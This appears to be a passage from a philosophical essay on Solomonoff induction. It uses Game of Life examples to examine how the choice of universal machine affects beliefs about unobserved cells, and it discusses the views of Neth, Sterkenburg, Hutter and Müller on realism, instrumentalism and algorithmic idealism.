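Some programs are hard to classify even for someone who knows the Game of Life. Suppose a program stores one bit, which records whether the bar is horizontal, and a formula that gives the state of any cell from that bit. The program uses the formula only for cell (3,2) and never writes out a grid, but applying the formula to all 25 cells would return a 1 for exactly three of them. The program has three live cells under a map that includes whatever it could compute, but no cells under a map that includes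 only what it stores.

In physics, too, the map can leave more than one world possible. Hutter numbers the points with fractional coordinates so that a string records exactly which of them lie inside a ball. The string doesn't determine whether any other points exist. Hutter notes that, by a theorem of logic, standard set theory has a model whose elements can all be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and so does every physical theory that physicists can express in it. He finds the usual interpretation, which has too many points to number this way, "just more convenient."

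### Programs without cells

The alternating program, the fair coin and the switching program have no cells. Together they have all but about a millionth of the weight, so the probability of the claim depends mostly on what T should be for a program without cells.

Another hypothesis that describes a world is a 32-bit program that computes a room where a timer switches a lamp on and off and a sensor reads the lamp. The claim is false in this world because the room has no live cells. The program has a quarter of the blinker world's weight. With this program included, three rules for handling the programs that describe no world give very different answers.

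| Rule for programs that describe no world | Probability of at least three live cells |
|---|---|
| Count the claim as false | 0.0000008 |
| Leave them out and rescale the other weights | 0.8 |
| Leave their weight undecided | between 0.0000008 and 0.9999998 |

The first rule counts a program's weight against the existence of anything the program doesn't compute. For example, a program that prints the water levels in a harbour from a stored table doesn't compute the Moon. While the record is short, programs like this have most of the weight, so under the first rule a few tide readings would imply that there is probably no Moon.

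The second rule's answer depends on only a millionth of the weight. The 0.8 also comes entirely from one program being two bits shorter than the other, since the blinker world and the lamp predicted the data equally well. The third rule avoids giving an unsupported answer, but its range is too wide to be useful.

The difficulty arises because Bayes' rule treats hypotheses as mutually exclusive. The programs are mutually exclusive as accounts of what is on the input tape, since the tape can't begin with two of them at once, but they may not be as statements about the world. If we take the alternating program to mean only that the bits alternate, it is also true in the blinker world, where they do alternate. Similarly, "it will rain" is more probable than "it will rain and the wind will be from the west", but that isn't evidence against a west wind. The alternating program rules out the grid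 only if we add the claim that there are no cells.

### Why more data don't help

The alternating program (H1) keeps its lead of about a million to one over the blinker world (H2) however long the alternation lasts, as the ratio of their posterior weights shows:

w(H1 | x) / w(H2 | x) = (2^−10 / 2^−30) × (ν₁(x) / ν₂(x)).

The two are observationally equivalent, so the second fraction is always 1 and the ratio stays at 2^20.

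When two hypotheses predict the same observations, only their prior weights distinguish them, and those weights depend on the choice of universal machine. Enough data can overcome a bad choice of weights only if the hypotheses make different predictions.

### The same data on a second machine

Suppose a second universal machine has a built-in instruction for running the Game of Life but no convenient way to flip a bit. On this machine, the alternating program is 15 bits long, the blinker world is 12 and the fair coin is 8. The blinker world now outweighs the alternating program by 2^3, or 8 to 1.

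The table compares the two machines as alternating bits come in. It leaves out the lamp and the switching program, and it counts the claim about live cells as false for programs without cells.

| Alternating bits so far | Alternation continues, first machine | Alternation continues, second machine | Three live cells, first machine | Three live cells, second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.533 | 0.0000002 | 0.058 |
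| 4 | 0.900 | 0.765 | 0.0000008 | 0.471 |
| 8 | 0.992 | 0.974 | 0.0000009 | 0.842 |
| 24 | 0.9999999 | 0.9999996 | 0.0000010 | 0.889 |

After 24 bits, both machines give the next 1 a probability above 0.999, and the two forecasts differ by less than a millionth. But the probability of at least three live cells is about one in a million on the first machine and 8/9 on the second. This probability rises on both machines as the coin loses weight, then levels off at a different value on each.

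The usual response to the charge that the choice of machine is arbitrary is the invariance theorem, by which description lengths on two universal machines differ by at most a constant. The lengths in this example are consistent with the theorem because they require a translator of at least 5 bits in one direction and 18 in the other, and real translators would probably be much longer.

By the theorem, M on one machine stays within a constant factor of M on the other. In the example, once the coin's weight is negligible, the total weight of the programs that fit the data is 2^−10 on the first machine and 9 × 2^−15 on the second. The first total stays about 3.6 times the second, however many more bits arrive. According to Sterkenburg, the t-th roots of the two probabilities for a sequence of t bits converge. Each root is the average factor per bit, and for 1,000 bits the roots are about 0.993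 and 0.992. He adds that even this doesn't guarantee that the predictions converge on every sequence. The difference between the machines on the claim about the cells can't be averaged in this way, because that claim doesn't involve a growing number of bits.

### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of the method also have a stronger theorem about predictions. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) presents it as a reply to the worry that some machines are "gruesome". The word alludes to "grue", a term the philosopher Nelson Goodman used in 1955. An emerald is grue if it has been observed and is green, or has not yet been observed and is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colors for the next one. Similarly, after ten zeros, a predictor on a natural machine predicts another zero. On a gruesome machine, it predicts a one, because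 "ten zeros and then ones" has a shorter program than "zeros forever".

The reply relies on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. If two probability distributions give probability zero to the same events, then as data come in, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event shrinks to zero, except on a set of sequences that has probability zero. The versions of M on different machines meet the theorem's condition once we normalise them, because each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other gives it.

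In this theorem, an event is a set of infinite observation sequences. "The bits alternate forever" is an event, and the two machines in the table soon give it nearly the same probability. "There are at least three live cells" isn't an event, because the same sequence 1010… can come from the grid or from a flipped bit. So the theorem doesn't apply to the gap between one in a million and 8/9.

Neth's own objection is that defenders combine this reply with another that undermines it. When critics say that no computer can run the method, defenders answer that computers can approximate it. But by Putnam's argument, every computable probability distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may exclude different sequences. If they do, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't apply to them.

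Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to M if we choose a suitable machine and suitable limits on the computation. One very crude approximation uses only the fair coin, and another divides its prior weight equally between the coin and the alternating program. If the data alternate, the first continues to give each bit a probability of one half and gives "the bits alternate forever" a probability of zero. The second gives that event a probability of one half at the start, 16/17 after four bits, and more than 0.9999999 after 24. The largest difference between the probabilities they give the same event therefore grows toward one, the maximum possible.

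Neth concludes that defenders of Solomonoff induction must choose between relying on approximations, whose predictions may depend forever on the choice of machine, and insisting on convergence, which leaves them with a method nobody can use. Admitting only approximations that agree on which events have probability zero would not give defenders what they want, because all of these exclude some computable sequence in advance, and the method's appeal was that it could learn any of them. A referee suggested to Neth that a reasoner could adopt M itself as its degrees of belief and use approximations only to report them. He replies that it is unclear whether anyone could adopt M, because a physical system can plausibly represent and act on only a computable distribution.

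He adds that the argument opposes the claim that M is a universal prior free of personal assumptions. It does not count against subjective Bayesians, who already accept that a prior expresses such assumptions. The dilemma leaves open the possibility that the choice of machine would eventually stop affecting the forecasts of an ideal reasoner, one that could compute M exactly. That reasoner's answer about the live cells would still depend on the machine.

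### What simplicity adds

Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for simplicity contributes anything to the theory. This weakens the argument that the weights carry information about the unobserved world because shorter hypotheses are more likely to be true. M is provably reliable because it is universal: for every hypothesis, M gives each sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. A mixture has this property whenever all its weights are positive, whether or not shorter programs get the larger weights.

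For example, if we swapped the weights of the alternating program and the blinker world, no forecast would change. If we swapped the weights of the alternating program and the switching program, the mixture would still learn the alternating sequence, but its total loss could exceed the alternating program's by up to 16 bits instead of 10.

A limit of 10 bits is better than one of 16, but which machine gives the better limit depends on the data. If the data followed the switching program, the exchange would lower the limit from 16 bits to 10. Giving more weight to short programs helps when the data have a short program on the chosen machine, and no theorem shows that they will. Sterkenburg also notes that every probability distribution corresponds to some measure of description length. The blinker world's long program on the first machine is therefore not independent evidence that the world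 is improbable, because the choice of machine determines both the program's length and the world's probability.

Past success wouldn't settle the question either. Even if scientists had always done well by preferring short programs, that success would only concern hypotheses that data could tell apart. Applying the same preference to hypotheses that data can't distinguish is an extrapolation, which may be reasonable but has to be defended as an extra assumption. Three positions differ on how to treat it.

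### Programs as instruments

An instrumentalist doesn't make this assumption and treats a program as a device for producing forecasts, not as a description of anything. The main argument for this view is that the method never uses the map T. Its theorems compare the probabilities of observation sequences, so leaving out the map doesn't reduce accuracy. An instrumentalist also doesn't need to decide what the alternating program implies about live cells.

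Instrumentalists can still say a lot about things that nobody happens to observe. Suppose the predictor chooses which cell the sensor reads in each generation, and a hypothesis has to predict the reading for every possible choice. AIXI's hypotheses similarly predict what the agent will perceive after each action. The alternating program prints the same bits whichever cell the predictor chooses, so a few readings from other cells would refute it. A program that predicts the reading correctly for every choice has to contain information about all 25 cells in some form. "There are three live cells" can then mean that, in each generation, three of the 25 choices would give a reading of 1. This translation needs no map from programs to worlds because it refers only to possible readings.

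The translation works only for places that a sensor could reach. For example, a predictor might see only a window of 20 by 20 cells in a much larger Game of Life grid. A glider, which has five live cells and moves diagonally, crosses the window on course to hit a square of four live cells far outside it, where no sensor will ever go. Someone who cares about the square may want to know whether to block the glider while it is still in the window. An instrumentalist can forecast every picture the window will show but has no probability for whether the glider will hit the square.

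The most serious objection to instrumentalism seems to be that people care about what happens after they die and in places they will never see, and they make decisions accordingly. An instrumentalist can say that these decisions rest on something other than Solomonoff's method, but then has to explain what that is.

### The glider outside the window

A realist says that the glider is still there after it leaves the window, because the simplest account of the pictures implies it. Under Conway's rules, applied everywhere, the glider keeps moving away from the window. A program that gets rid of it needs extra instructions to compute a margin around the window and erase the glider there. If the grid ended at the edge of the window instead, the glider would run into the edge and turn into a square of four live cells, which would remain in view.

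Suppose the program that erases the glider is 20 bits longer than the one that keeps it. The program that keeps it then has 2^20 times the weight. Both programs describe a world, so T has a clear value for each. As the record grows, a program that stores all the pictures becomes too long to have significant weight. The realist's argument also fits Yudkowsky's point that a program's length depends on its laws and not on the number of things they produce.

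Hutter also calls program length a quantitative, objective way to choose between theories that are so far predictively indistinguishable. He would like someone to work out whether string theory or the standard model with gravity has the shorter program, although he guesses that they are about the same. Unlike the two glider programs, which will never make different predictions, such theories may be separable by a later experiment. If they are, choosing the shorter one amounts to a forecast that could turn out wrong.

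The factor of 2^20 is a problem for the realist because the alternating program also outweighs the blinker world by that factor on the first machine. If odds of a million to one are a good reason to believe in the glider, they seem to be an equally good reason not to believe in the blinker, even when it exists. A realist can plausibly reply that alternating bits are unusually poor data and that the shortest programs for data as rich as ours contain worlds, but nobody has proved this.

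The realist also has to say which machine measures simplicity correctly. On a machine with a built-in command that erases everything far outside the window, erasing the glider might take no extra bits, and keeping it might take 20. The theorems apply equally to all universal machines, so they give no reason to reject this one. If we reject it as unnatural, we are relying on our existing beliefs about what the world is like, and the weights were supposed to support those beliefs.

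Hutter suggests that a non-trivial world program might be evidence for an objective reality. His construction already assumes an objective world, so it can't provide independent support for one. Testing the suggestion would require a rival theory without an objective world, so that we could compare how probable the data are under each.

### Observations first

Müller's theory, which starts from the observer's states, is such a rival. *Algorithmic Idealism* generalizes it by letting an observer's "self state" be any abstract pattern of information and letting any universal method of induction set the probabilities for the next state. In the version Müller calls the bit model, states are strings of bits, M sets the probabilities, and each new state adds one bit to the last.

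Müller derives the appearance of a world from a theorem he calls inverse Solomonoff induction. The ordinary convergence theorem shows that if data come from a computable distribution μ, M's forecasts approach those of μ. If the data instead follow M, the inverse theorem gives every computable μ a probability of at least 2^−K(μ) that M's forecasts come to agree with its own, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. If that program is 10 bits long, the probability is at least 1/1,024.

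Once the forecasts agree, observers can treat the program's computation as their surroundings. It starts from a simple state and follows simple laws, much as our universe seems to have done since the big bang. But 2^−K(μ) is only the minimum weight for each distribution μ. With Hutter's guess of 16,000 bits for the laws of physics, the minimum for a world like ours is 2^−16,000. The theorem guarantees a larger minimum for simple laws than for complicated ones, but it doesn't make any particular laws likely.

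In Hutter's theory, there is an objective world, and the programs for the world and the observer are random. An observation sequence then has the probability that M gives it, up to a constant factor. In Müller's theory, there is no underlying world, but the observer still receives data with M's probabilities. No observations can favour one theory over the other by more than that constant factor, so a non-trivial world program in the shortest account is at best weak evidence for an objective reality.

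Müller accepts that the apparent world isn't unique. The computations need only exist as mathematics, and induction identifies them only "up to predictive equivalence." An observer in an undisturbed simulation could infer the simulated world alone or a larger world with a computer running it, and neither answer would be more correct. The grid and the flipped bit likewise both fit 1010…, and on this view there is no further fact about which computation is real.

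Müller argues that other observers can be real in a definite sense, though this view may again look like solipsism. If Alice's apparent world contains a person, Bob, whose brain encodes a self state, the laws of her world give probabilities for what will happen to the brain, and the method of induction gives probabilities for what will happen to the self state. In the bit model, these probabilities converge as Bob's state takes in more data. So if Alice can predict that the Bob she sees will watch the sun rise, there is a first-person Bob who will probably experience a sunrise.

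A person's probable experiences can also differ from what an outside observer sees happen to them. In one of Müller's examples, a programmer watches Charlie, an inhabitant of a simulated world. The programmer then puts a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house, which nothing in that world could explain. The Charlie on the screen will be astonished. But Charlie's self state contains no hint of a rabbit, so from her own point of view, ordinary life probably goes on without one. Müller calls the figure on the screen a "probabilistic changeling". Nobody outside the simulation could check this, because the figure would have the same memories in either case. Müller accepts that, and wants physics to cover experiments whose results only one person can learn.

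A more serious problem comes from the choice of machine. In the bit model, a statement is a prediction only if it holds for every universal machine. This is a principled response to the example with two machines, because it rules out both answers about the live cells. But it also rules out nearly every forecast about a single bit, since for any finite string, some universal machine gives the next bit a probability close to 0 and another gives it a probability close to 1. Only statements about the long run remain, although the theory is meant to predict what observers will see next. Müller regards the bit model as preliminary and is working on a replacement, mainly because the bit model's self states can never forget anything. A replacement that allowed forgetting would still need a way to assign a probability to the next observation without choosing a machine.
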